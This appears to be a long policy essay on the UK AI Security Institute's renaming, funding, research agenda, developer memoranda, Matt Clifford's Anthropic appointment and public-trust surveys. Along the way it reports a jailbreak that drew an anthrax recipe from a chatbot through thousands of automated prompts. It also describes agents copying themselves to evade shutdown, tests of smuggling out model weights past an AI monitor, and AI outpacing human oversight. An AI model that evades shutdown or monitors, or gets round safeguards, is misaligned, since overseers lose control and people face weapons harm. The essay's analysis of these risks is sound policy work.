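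A chatbot that helps someone make a weapon is both a safety and a security concern. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first but gave them a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts, according to the report, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which The Indian Express carried. Nobody on either side of the argument wanted AISI to stop this kind of testing.

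An agent that evades its operators is harder to classify. A company might give an agent a long programming task, and the agent might copy itself to another server, so that switching off the first copy no longer stops it. No criminal or foreign state is involved. Critics would call this a safety problem, and by TechRadar's definition it might not be a security problem at all. Kyle included it, telling the conference that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

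The press release did not mention loss of control, however, which probably added to the confusion. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that AISI would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. This was partly wrong, because AISI was still focusing on a large part of those risks. Of the three examples, Kyle had removed only the hiring software.

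### The case for a survival strategy

The survival argument has three steps:

1. If ministers, companies or the American government see an institute as a brake on growth, it will lose money and access to models.
2. Governments protect spending on national security when they cut other budgets, and the Trump administration accepts work on security that it would dislike under the name of safety.
3. AISI can therefore do the same work for longer as a security institute.

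The idea that Kyle or AISI's leaders chose the name to protect the institute is an inference from the timing and from what happened afterwards. Kyle did not give this reason in his speech, his statement to Parliament or his letter to the Commons science committee. A reporter for Computing came fairly close to suggesting it at the time, seeing the new name as further evidence that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth. But that is a claim about the government's general direction.

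Kyle's own speech offers some support for the first step. He would probably not have promised that testing was no barrier to the market unless he thought companies or other governments might suspect it was. AISI had good reason to care about such suspicions, since it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. But the published record does not suggest that AISI's budget was in danger at home. Ministers had just accepted Clifford's recommendation to keep funding the institute.

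The American institute's history supports part of the second step. It was called the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024, when it and AISI jointly tested an OpenAI model. By May 2026 the New York Times was calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in November the Associated Press (2026) used a longer name that included "Super Intelligence". The Americans had dropped "safety" too, so the word was probably unwelcome in Washington. A more acceptable name may have helped the agency survive, but it still received only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

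For more than a year, AISI's access to American models was also consistent with the argument. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. At the time, the Trump administration was considering its own rules for vetting models, some of them similar to the British approach.

The interruption of September 2026 fits this explanation less well, because an American official gave security as the reason. Britain and the Trump administration could work together on security, but it was also a respectable reason for Washington to keep a powerful model to itself. If a frontier model is a national security asset, early access for an ally is a favour, and AISI's new name did not help it argue otherwise.

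### Money and staff after the renaming

AISI was well funded as a security institute. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for the following years, gave it £240 million, which the UK government meant it to use to expand model testing, basic safety research, and work on how well society copes with AI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article of September 2026, put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and called the institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million. If that total is comparable with the £240 million, about two-thirds of the money came through the 2025 review.

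The Budget of November 2026 added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI has to share this money, and 10 Downing Street did not say how much AISI would get. The announcement lends some support to the second step of the argument, because a Chancellor looking for savings would find it hard to cut frontier model testing that ministers had presented alongside the defence of hospitals against hackers.

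AISI might have received just as much money under its old name. Ministers had promised to fund it before they renamed it, and the models became much more capable in the meantime.

AISI's staff also grew, from more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 by January 2026, according to the government. Four months later, the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, which is hard to reconcile with the government's figure unless one of them was a loose estimate. AISI also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. It named Adam Beaumont as interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications and protects government networks.

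### Whether the work stayed the same

AISI published its research priorities in May 2025, three months after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk. Three of them are security subjects in the ordinary sense: cyber-attacks, criminal misuse, and science that could help to make weapons. The other three would have suited an institute with "safety" in its name:

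- Autonomous systems, which covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. AISI had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model had to smuggle out a copy of a model while doing a legitimate job and without another AI system noticing.
- Societal resilience, a new line of work for 2025. Staff planned to study what happens when people rely on AI too much, when many agents interact in a market, or when changes in the labour market threaten economic stability.
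- Human influence, which covers persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. AISI also planned to find out whether people who take advice from AI on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

AISI interpreted the "security" in its new name broadly, since bad medical advice from a chatbot is not a security threat in any usual sense. Manipulation and damage to democracy remained from the 2023 remit. None of the six covers discrimination or privacy, although individual projects may touch on them.

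AISI also funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. That total is about two-fifths of the annual budget Mint reported for AISI, though some of the money came from partners outside the government. The programme suggests that AISI has not retreated into cybersecurity.

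AISI's blog gives a rough idea of how its output changed. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. Sorted by title and summary, they divide like this:

| Main subject of the post | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyber-attacks, weapons, crime and safeguards | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
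| Loss of control | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Effects on society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Methods, general news, and tests covering several risks | 19 (76%) | 27 (38%) |

Another reader would sort some of these posts differently. Blog posts are also a poor measure of how much work went into a subject, and AISI keeps part of its work on weapons secret. The early figures are too small to show a trend in any one subject. But the later list has about as many posts on loss of control as on misuse, which is strong evidence that AISI did not give up on loss of control. Among the posts with a clear subject, the share on society fell from a third to under a fifth, though the earlier share was only two posts.

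The institute has done nontrivial research on society, including a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, and a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks.

The third step of the survival argument therefore holds up fairly well for loss of control and some effects on society, but it fails for discrimination, at least as a matter of policy. Kyle removed the Conservatives' written commitment on discrimination, though the practical loss may have been small. None of the 25 titles and summaries from before the renaming mentions discrimination either, so AISI seems to have done little public work on it even when its remit allowed it.

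### Harms without an institution

A written commitment has some value even when nobody has met it, because campaigners can ask why. After February 2025, the official answer to such questions about bias was that it was outside AISI's remit.

Critics disagreed with the change for different reasons. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about AISI's new closeness to the military. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It adds that frontier models have security flaws, so using them there could endanger national security. Kyle had described the partnership as a way of assessing models and did not mention military use. But AI Now's concern is reasonable, since an institute that works closely with the Ministry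 of Defence might find it harder to criticise a system the ministry wanted to buy.

Before the renaming, the Ada Lovelace Institute had found a more basic problem after speaking to dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society who worked on testing AI. Its paper *Safety first?* concludes that testing a model has some value but cannot establish whether products built on that model are safe for people in real conditions. One reason is that developers can easily game the tests by training a model on the questions it will face or choosing tests it is likely to pass.

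In the hiring example, the model underneath the software might pass every test for bias, but the software would still learn to prefer men if the employer gave it records of past appointments that were mostly of men. AISI would have missed this under its old remit too, unless it had begun to test products in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument suggests that restoring bias to AISI's remit would not be enough. Somebody would have to examine the software where employers use it, and Kyle did not give anybody that job when he removed bias from the remit.

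In a letter to Chi Onwurah on 24 February 2025, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through its work on assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination. A division of labour makes sense here because an expert in chemical weapons has no special knowledge of recruitment, and a single institute that tried to cover every harm from AI might do all of it badly.

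The two schemes Kyle named mainly help organisations that already want to be fair. An employer that ignored both could keep using the software until an applicant brought a claim or a regulator investigated, and the applicant may not know that software had rejected her. Kyle's answer also depended on DSIT, and when Burnham abolished the department, ministers did not say in their statement who would take over assurance.

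AISI works on remote catastrophes, but its criminal misuse team also deals with fraud and child abuse, which hurt ordinary people every day. These harms involve an offender whom the state already wants to catch, whereas a biased hiring tool may involve only a careless employer. Work on bias was also more likely than work on fraud to provoke a quarrel with the Trump administration. Kyle may have dropped it to protect AISI, though he never said so.

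### The letter to Burnham

Over the last weekend of November 2026, AISI wrote to Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. He read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee on 30 November and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon.

AISI told him that capabilities were advancing rapidly and that companies were using AI to build their next models, a practice that appeared to be accelerating. According to LBC, AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. AISI believed, also with a high degree of uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It thought the consequences could be significant.

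AISI was more definite about the present, writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same article attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Associated Press attributes those words to Burnham, who may have been reading from the letter. The difference matters a little because the phrase expresses more confidence than the other passages on the subject.

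ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links Burnham's warning to AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. These measurements cover one skill and do not show how close AI is to designing its own successor.

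The claim about oversight is harder to measure. A lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that they will fail. AISI's published findings had become more worrying during the year, though. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered two years of tests in areas critical to "national security and public safety". At that point, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models had caused harm of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people on the internet.

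In that report, AISI also said that its testers had needed several hours to find a general way round the safeguards of later models, compared with only minutes for earlier ones, although they still got past every system they tested. Some protections can improve quickly, which is one reason to read AISI's uncertainty as sincere rather than as politely worded alarm.

The letter is strong evidence that AISI kept worrying about loss of control after it was renamed. In 2023 the founding paper suggested that AISI might track whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. Three years later, AISI was warning the Prime Minister about that same possibility. It could happen without any criminal or hostile state, so the warning indicates that AISI did not think of security only as protection from attackers.

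The name may have made Burnham more willing to listen, but this is impossible to establish because the letter reached him days after the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted by The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

The letter is much weaker evidence about the other concerns in AISI's original remit. The passages Burnham read out were about very capable systems and whether people can control them, so they could not show whether AISI was still interested in, for example, how chatbots affect voters. Its research agenda and blog are better guides to that. But the letter does show that "security" can cover a danger with no attacker, so the new name did not require Kyle to exclude discrimination. He made that choice separately, and a later minister could reverse it without renaming AISI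 again.

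## Seeking influence over frontier AI without rules for its developers

AISI's tests give Britain one kind of influence over frontier models. In the third part of the action plan, Clifford proposed that Britain seek another by helping companies build the models and asking for a say in return.

### The exchange in recommendation 50

Clifford's distinction between an AI maker and an AI taker is about both money and power. In his foreword to the UK government's response, Starmer described it in terms of trade, writing that some countries would export AI breakthroughs and others would have to import them. Clifford predicted that the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate, "including their approach to safety", would have huge influence over everyone's lives. A taker could buy the best models and still have no part in those decisions.

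To become a maker, Britain would need national champions, meaning British companies at the frontier of some important layer of AI, such as chips, models or the products built on them. Clifford doubted that investors alone would fund a new challenger to the leading companies in the next two or three years. He wanted the government to be much more active, citing as examples Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. He also wanted Britain to be "the best state partner" to companies already building frontier AI. These aims can conflict, because a British challenger would compete with the American companies Britain was courting.

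In recommendation 50 of the plan, which the UK government published, Clifford proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would offer companies investment, sites for computing, access to valuable British data, help with recruiting from abroad and close work with the national security community. In return, it should secure for Britain "economic upside from, and influence on, governance of frontier AI". He did not say what form the influence would take, which could range from a right to read a company's safety tests to a far more valuable right to veto a release.

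Ministers marked the recommendation "Agree" but described only part of it. They listed sites, data, recruitment and links with the security community as support for the companies. They left out direct investment, which they funded later. They also left out influence over governance and referred instead to a chance to "secure a stake" that would strengthen Britain's leadership, protect its economic security and benefit its citizens. They did not say what the government would ask of the companies on safety.

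### Why a stake might come before rules

The case for this policy is that a country gains influence over the safety of frontier AI by hosting or owning part of its development. On this view, strict early rules would drive developers elsewhere and Britain would lose that influence, so it should secure its stake first and consider rules later.

Clifford made only part of this argument. He wanted to preserve Britain's light approach, but he also wanted early clarity about frontier rules. Ministers came closer to it in practice, signing partnerships and funding the new unit while the promised bill failed to appear. The argument also depends on Britain finding it at least as easy to impose rules later as it would now, which its supporters rarely state.

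### Shares and data centres

The fund is far too small to buy a meaningful share of a leading developer. Sovereign AI, as the unit is now called, offers an early-stage company up to £10 million of investment on market terms, fast-tracked visas and up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. It announced its first group of companies on 16 April 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, an American government briefing that values the whole £500 million programme at $675 million. In August, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal for computing power with the British firm Nscale, about 67 times the value of the programme.

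A small shareholder in a start-up may get regular information and perhaps a board seat, depending on the contract. "Market terms" suggests that the unit asks for roughly what a private investor would, and private investors do not usually ask for the power to stop a release on safety grounds. In January 2026, the UK government reported on how it was securing a stake in frontier AI and gave as its example OpenBind, a project to create data for drug discovery. OpenBind may well be a good use of public money, but it gives Britain no say in how OpenAI contains an agent during a test.

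The best reply is that the unit is investing in companies that might reach the frontier later. Clifford expected new fields such as robotics and AI for science to matter, and an early stake in the next DeepMind would be valuable. But the stake would normally shrink as the company raised more money, and the influence would come years after today's models.

The government also has leverage over data centres, because it decides on planning, helps with grid connections and offers cheaper energy in some of the AI Growth Zones, the areas it has chosen for them. It could make planning approval or either form of help conditional on safety commitments. Its January 2026 account of the first five zones reported £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but mentioned no condition on the safety of the models that would run there. Such a condition would have limits, since a company can train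 a model in Texas and use a data centre in Lanarkshire only to answer customers' questions.

In June 2026, the United States used export controls to cut off foreign users of two models from Anthropic, an American company, without needing to own any of it. This supports part of the argument for hosting developers, because a government has more power over people and property within its borders. But that power comes from being able to make binding rules, so a country that attracts developers by promising not to bind them gives up much of the influence it hoped to gain.

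### What the companies promised in writing

Britain's partnerships with the developers are based on memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of what two parties intend to do. The government signed one with each of the three leading Western developers in 2025.

The first agreement was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in which Anthropic and DSIT agreed to continue their research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to reduce the risks. The rest of the memorandum is mostly about public services, science and the economy.

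OpenAI's commitments were vaguer. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), OpenAI agreed to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks. Every specific step is something the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards, so OpenAI could do none of them and still act consistently with the text.

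Google made the most extensive commitments. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it promised AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and more information about emerging risks, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. But the 36-month agreement does not define priority access or specify that AISI will see every model before release. The company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), emphasised basic research on security and safety.

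All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not enforce their promises in court. No company promised to delay a launch, fix a fault that AISI found or report a dangerous incident within a set time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. This did not clearly break its memorandum, which covers continued research and contains no promise about each new model.

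Google's memorandum also provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts. This sensibly protects other bidders, but it stops ministers from using contracts to reward Google for opening its models to AISI. Ministers could still require every bidder to meet the same safety standard, and a supplier that broke a binding contract would face consequences that no company faces under a memorandum.

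Britain probably did not need a stake to get these memoranda. Australia has no frontier developer, yet its government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April whose aims include keeping Australians safe (Australian Government, 2026), though Australia may have had other things to offer. AISI also began testing models before Clifford wrote the plan, which suggests that technical skill and the companies' desire for good relations with governments can be enough to secure access.

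An agreement between governments was not much more secure. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the US and Britain agreed to strengthen the partnership between AISI and its American counterpart and to exchange staff. But in September 2026, the US government asked two companies to keep new models from AISI.

### Whether rules drive developers away

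A company that dislikes a country's rules could close its laboratory there, withhold a product or make its next investment elsewhere. These responses would affect Britain very differently, and evidence about one is not good evidence about the others.

California is a useful test of whether regulation drives AI developers away, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a state bill on frontier models and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed that bill, but in September 2025 he signed a narrower one. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. None of the three companies is known to have moved its headquarters in response.

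California's experience is only a partial guide for Britain. California's law mostly requires openness and does not let the state block a release. San Francisco also has so many AI researchers and investors that a company would probably lose more by leaving than by moving a team out of London. New York and Illinois have also adopted frontier laws, but these are too recent to show whether developers will move.

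The European Union is a better comparison for the risk of losing products. Since August 2025, its rules on general-purpose models have applied to any company that supplies one in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

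Meta had also withheld some models from Europe in 2024, before these duties applied, but that dispute was largely about data protection. It shows that a large company will withhold a product over regulation, but not that frontier safety rules would have the same effect. Under the law as the EU first passed it, the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching the new duties until August 2026. For a year, companies bore some compliance costs but risked little by breaching the duties, so their behaviour in that year is weak evidence of how they would respond to strict enforcement.

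Britain has some evidence of its own that companies will invest and cooperate with the government while binding rules are pending. Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of such rules for frontier developers. Six months later, ministers promised to consult on the law and, in the same paper, reported more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres announced since that July. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed their memoranda while the government still officially planned to legislate. By December 2025, DSIT (2025) was claiming that a pact with the United States had helped to secure over £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone.

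These figures are for announced investments, some of which may never arrive. Investors may also have guessed correctly that the law would be late. Still, if the prospect of a narrow frontier law deterred companies, one would expect some sign of it in those months, and ministers were instead announcing record sums.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that duties to publish safety plans and report incidents drive developers away. It does not show what would happen if a regulator could pause training or block a launch, as the Commons business committee proposed, because neither California nor the EU has yet seriously tested such a power against a leading developer.

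### Bargaining power after the deal

Political economists' theory of the obsolescing bargain favours securing investment before regulating. Before a company builds a mine, it can demand low taxes by threatening to go elsewhere. Once it has spent the money, it cannot move the mine, and the government can ask for more. On this view, Britain should fill its Growth Zones with data centres and regulate afterwards.

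The theory fits the owner of a data centre fairly well but an AI developer less well, because a developer can rent computing power from a firm such as Nscale and move its work when the contract ends. The company tied to Britain may therefore not be the one that decides how to test a model.

Software customers often become dependent on their suppliers. Anthropic says DSIT chose it to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant will first help people find work and training. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments to turbocharge* reports that by July 2025 an OpenAI model was already sorting public responses to consultations in a Whitehall tool called Consult. If a department builds its procedures around one company's model, it has to retrain staff and retest everything when it switches, which gives its minister a practical reason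 not to quarrel with the supplier.

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that part of the attraction for OpenAI might be that regulators who depend on its tools could be more inclined to favour it. That was speculation about motive, and no public evidence shows a British official treating a supplier leniently for this reason. The article also noted that the government was free to take a better offer from Anthropic.

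Competition of that kind protects the government. Clifford wanted it to use systems that work together, reuse its own code, and require contractors to keep considering newer technology. Departments can then switch to another supplier if one doubles its prices or refuses to cooperate with AISI. They have less protection if all the suppliers oppose the same law or an American order covers them all.

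If ministers want safety commitments in exchange for data, they should get those commitments before handing the data over, because Britain cannot recall a data set that a company has already used to train a model. The order matters less for supercomputer time, which Britain could withdraw from a start-up next month.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, because officials who have worked with the developers know more about frontier models and could write better rules. But most of that knowledge comes from AISI's tests, which Britain had without owning anything. The weakest part of the argument is the idea that Britain can safely leave rules until later, since they are likely to become harder to impose as the state relies more on these companies.

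### Conditions for selling in Britain

Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, but the usual argument is that Britain can still regulate them by setting conditions for selling in its market. A Swiss drug company, for example, needs a licence to sell a medicine in Britain, and British inspectors may visit a factory abroad to check how the company makes it.

Parliament could similarly require developers, as a condition of selling frontier models in Britain, to report serious incidents wherever they happen, including in a Californian laboratory before the model is on sale. This would cover some of the behaviour that caused the incidents of summer 2026, but it would not apply to a developer that sells nothing in Britain.

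The threat to close the market has to be believable. The British market is attractive but far from essential to a company with customers worldwide. A developer would probably rather report its incidents than lose that market, but it might leave if every launch were delayed by six months. British hospitals and businesses would then have to do without the product. Market access is better leverage for light duties than for burdensome ones, and it works best before the government itself depends on the product.

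### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind complicates every side of this argument. It has its headquarters in London and a British chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Clifford counts it among Britain's "local AI winners". But Google, now owned by Alphabet, bought it in 2014. Although Hassabis signed the 2025 memorandum for the company, the party named in it is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

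Supporters of the stake argument can fairly cite what Britain got from Google. The company made the firmest of the three promises of access, and it also gave British scientists priority access to its latest AI tools for science. By October 2026, AISI had tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while AISI's access to the other companies' newest models was less clear. Years of close contact in London may have helped with all of this.

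But Britain has no shares or votes in Alphabet, which can move money, staff and computing power between London and California. DeepMind's founders reportedly spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, an effort that failed in 2021. If they could not get that from inside the company, ministers should not expect their good relations with Hassabis to settle a dispute with Alphabet over a model release. An American export ban would also bind Google, wherever its researchers worked.

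DeepMind also poses the most serious problem for supporters of a British law. If Parliament regulated how companies train and test models in British laboratories, DeepMind would bear most of the burden while its American rivals did the same work in San Francisco. Alphabet could start its next risky project in Mountain View without closing the London office, and Britain would lose both the work and the chance to oversee it.

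A condition for selling AI in Britain would avoid much of this, because it would apply equally to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Parliament could also regulate dangerous work done in British laboratories, but it would have to weigh the extra protection against the incentive for companies to move that work abroad.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

A government that seeks influence over AI companies through partnership needs people who can bargain with them on its behalf. The person who wrote recommendation 50 went to work for one of these companies in 2026.

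After writing the plan, Clifford became the Prime Minister's unpaid adviser on AI opportunities. In *Matt Clifford*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) said that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed measures to deal with possible conflicts. Clifford left that role in 2025 but still chaired ARIA, the public research funder, when Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that it had hired him as managing director of international affairs. He would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's.

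Clifford intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah objected two days later in a letter for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that he saw at ARIA, and whether any conflict of interest was too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so Clifford was joining a supplier of the agency he chaired. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) also warned that he could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

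The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied for the government on 18 September. He wrote that officials had learned of the job on 31 July, assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to the company's advantage. The department had therefore considered the problem before the public knew about it and decided that Clifford could stay.

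Clifford had resigned by the time McDonald replied. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Onwurah said that the decision was right and that important questions remained.

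At the business secretary's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. The safeguards became stricter for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. McDonald said he was confident in them but asked officials to consider strengthening how the new department handled conflicts of interest. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when stepping back from decisions is not enough.

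Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). McDonald's letter to Onwurah described the safeguards but did not include the assessment.

In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, officials advising on Sunak's job at Anthropic gave weight to the 14 months since he had last had access to government information, and to his confirmation that he would not advise on specific British policies. Stricter treatment of Sunak is reasonable because a former prime minister knows more secrets than the chair of ARIA, but Clifford had no gap between his two jobs and held both for two months.

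Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and The Next Web found no evidence that he had. Anthropic said he had no involvement in its commercial discussions with ARIA. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised the broader concern that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's bargaining position when it later wants to argue for caution.

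Clifford gave a more hopeful account of his move. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes him as saying that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. He may persuade the company to give other countries more of a say. But he would do so as its employee, and Britain would have no more right to a say than it has under the memorandum.

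## Whether safety and public trust increase the use of AI

When critics say that the action plan put growth before protection, ministers reply that growth depends on protection, because people avoid technology they don't trust and trust AI more when someone keeps it safe. MPs now use the same argument to demand more legislation from ministers.

### The argument on both sides

Clifford wrote in the action plan that the UK government published that well-designed regulation and effective assurance tools "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". The government sounded surer in its response, writing that the right regulatory regime "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy". Kyle told the Commons the same day that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence", as quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). He thought that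 a fearful public had too often failed to grasp what British science could offer.

By December 2025 a minister was defending relaxed rules as a way to build trust. The minister told MPs that the AI Growth Lab would "help drive trust" by giving companies a safe space for trials that regulators would monitor closely (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The argument is most convincing for products such as software that reads hospital scans. A hospital manager may refuse to buy it if patients object, or if she fears a lawsuit after a missed tumour. Independent checks and clear rules on liability could remove both worries. More hospitals would then buy the software, and the extra sales might easily cover the cost of the checks. Another version of the argument is that one terrible accident could turn the public against AI in general, including the harmless kinds. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a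 backlash like this if government action fell too far behind what people expect.

Critics of the government's approach mostly agree that safety and public trust increase the use of AI. The Commons business committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* that effective protections would give more businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt AI, the Society for Computers & Law reported. A UK Parliament transcript shows a member of the human rights committee asking a witness to agree that strong guardrails prevent harm and promote public trust. The business committee concluded that Britain needed a bill and a regulator, while ministers have used the same reasoning to defend voluntary tests, sandboxes and a market in assurance.

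For the ministers' version to work, four things have to be true:

- Distrust holds back the use of AI.
- Protections increase trust.
- The extra use outweighs any use lost to the cost of compliance.
- The measures the government has chosen are ones that increase trust.

A critic who wants a new law needs the first three as well, and has to show that the law would be reassuring.

Both sides also use "trust" loosely. Trust is people's attitude to a product, which can differ from how trustworthy the product is. An advertising campaign can increase trust in a bad chatbot, and a developer can quietly fix a dangerous fault without increasing anyone's trust in the product. A minister who cared only about adoption could therefore rely on advertising instead of making AI safer.

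A company's confidence is different from the public's trust. A company may invest because the rules are clear, but it may also invest because they impose few requirements or because injured customers would struggle to sue. Customers who knew either of those things would probably trust it less. Frontier safety is even less relevant to most buying decisions, since a builder can't learn from AISI's tests whether an AI tool will price a loft conversion correctly.

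### What people say would reassure them

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran its survey with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, they questioned 3,513 people from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. They asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and respondents could choose several answers. Laws and regulations were the most common answer, at 72%, up from 62% in the 2022/23 survey. They were followed by procedures for appealing against AI's decisions, at 65%, and information about how a system had made a decision, at 61%.

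This is good evidence that people want rules, but weaker evidence that rules would change what they do, because saying they would feel more comfortable doesn't commit them to doing anything. The answer also didn't specify a law. Some people may have had in mind a ban on deepfakes and others a licence for frontier models, so the full 72% can't be counted as support for either.

A much larger official survey has the same limitation, because it did not ask whether government legislation on AI would lead anyone to use it more. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 80% agreed that government legislation was needed to make AI safer, including 59% who agreed strongly, and 78% agreed that it was needed to make the development of AI more transparent.

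Whether the public appears to distrust AI depends on what a survey asks. The government published the fourth wave of its attitudes tracker, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a month before the action plan. Of more than 5,000 respondents, 43% thought AI would have a positive impact on society and 33% a negative one, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*. But Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, which reports polling with the Tony Blair Institute, found that in several areas more people saw AI as a risk than as an opportunity. These findings are compatible, since someone may expect AI to do good overall and still fear its effects in particular areas. In DSIT's newer survey, adults scored AI's overall impact on society from 1 to 10, and 58% chose a number from 4 to 7. Only 8% chose the lowest score and 2% the highest. Most people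 seem undecided or ambivalent, and a government could still win or lose their support.

### People who use chatbots they distrust

Many people use AI despite distrusting it. In the DSIT survey, 59% of adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, in the previous three months, and 74% named inaccurate information as a risk of AI. Even if the other 26% had all used generative AI, another 33% of adults must have both used it and named this risk, which is more than half of all users.

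The survey contains a more direct measure of distrust. Only 35% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in big technology companies to keep personal data safe. By the same reasoning, at least 24% of adults had used generative AI without that level of trust.

This counts against the claim that people will not use AI until they trust it. But trust may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it, since they use chatbots mostly for tasks where a mistake does little harm. Among users who completed the survey online, 58% had used AI to write or edit documents, but only 16% for help with legal or financial issues and 10% for support with emotional or relationship issues. Similarly, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 67% of people had used a language model to search for answers or were open to doing so, compared with 53% for help with a job application. How often people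 do each task also matters, since most people write emails more often than they consult a lawyer.

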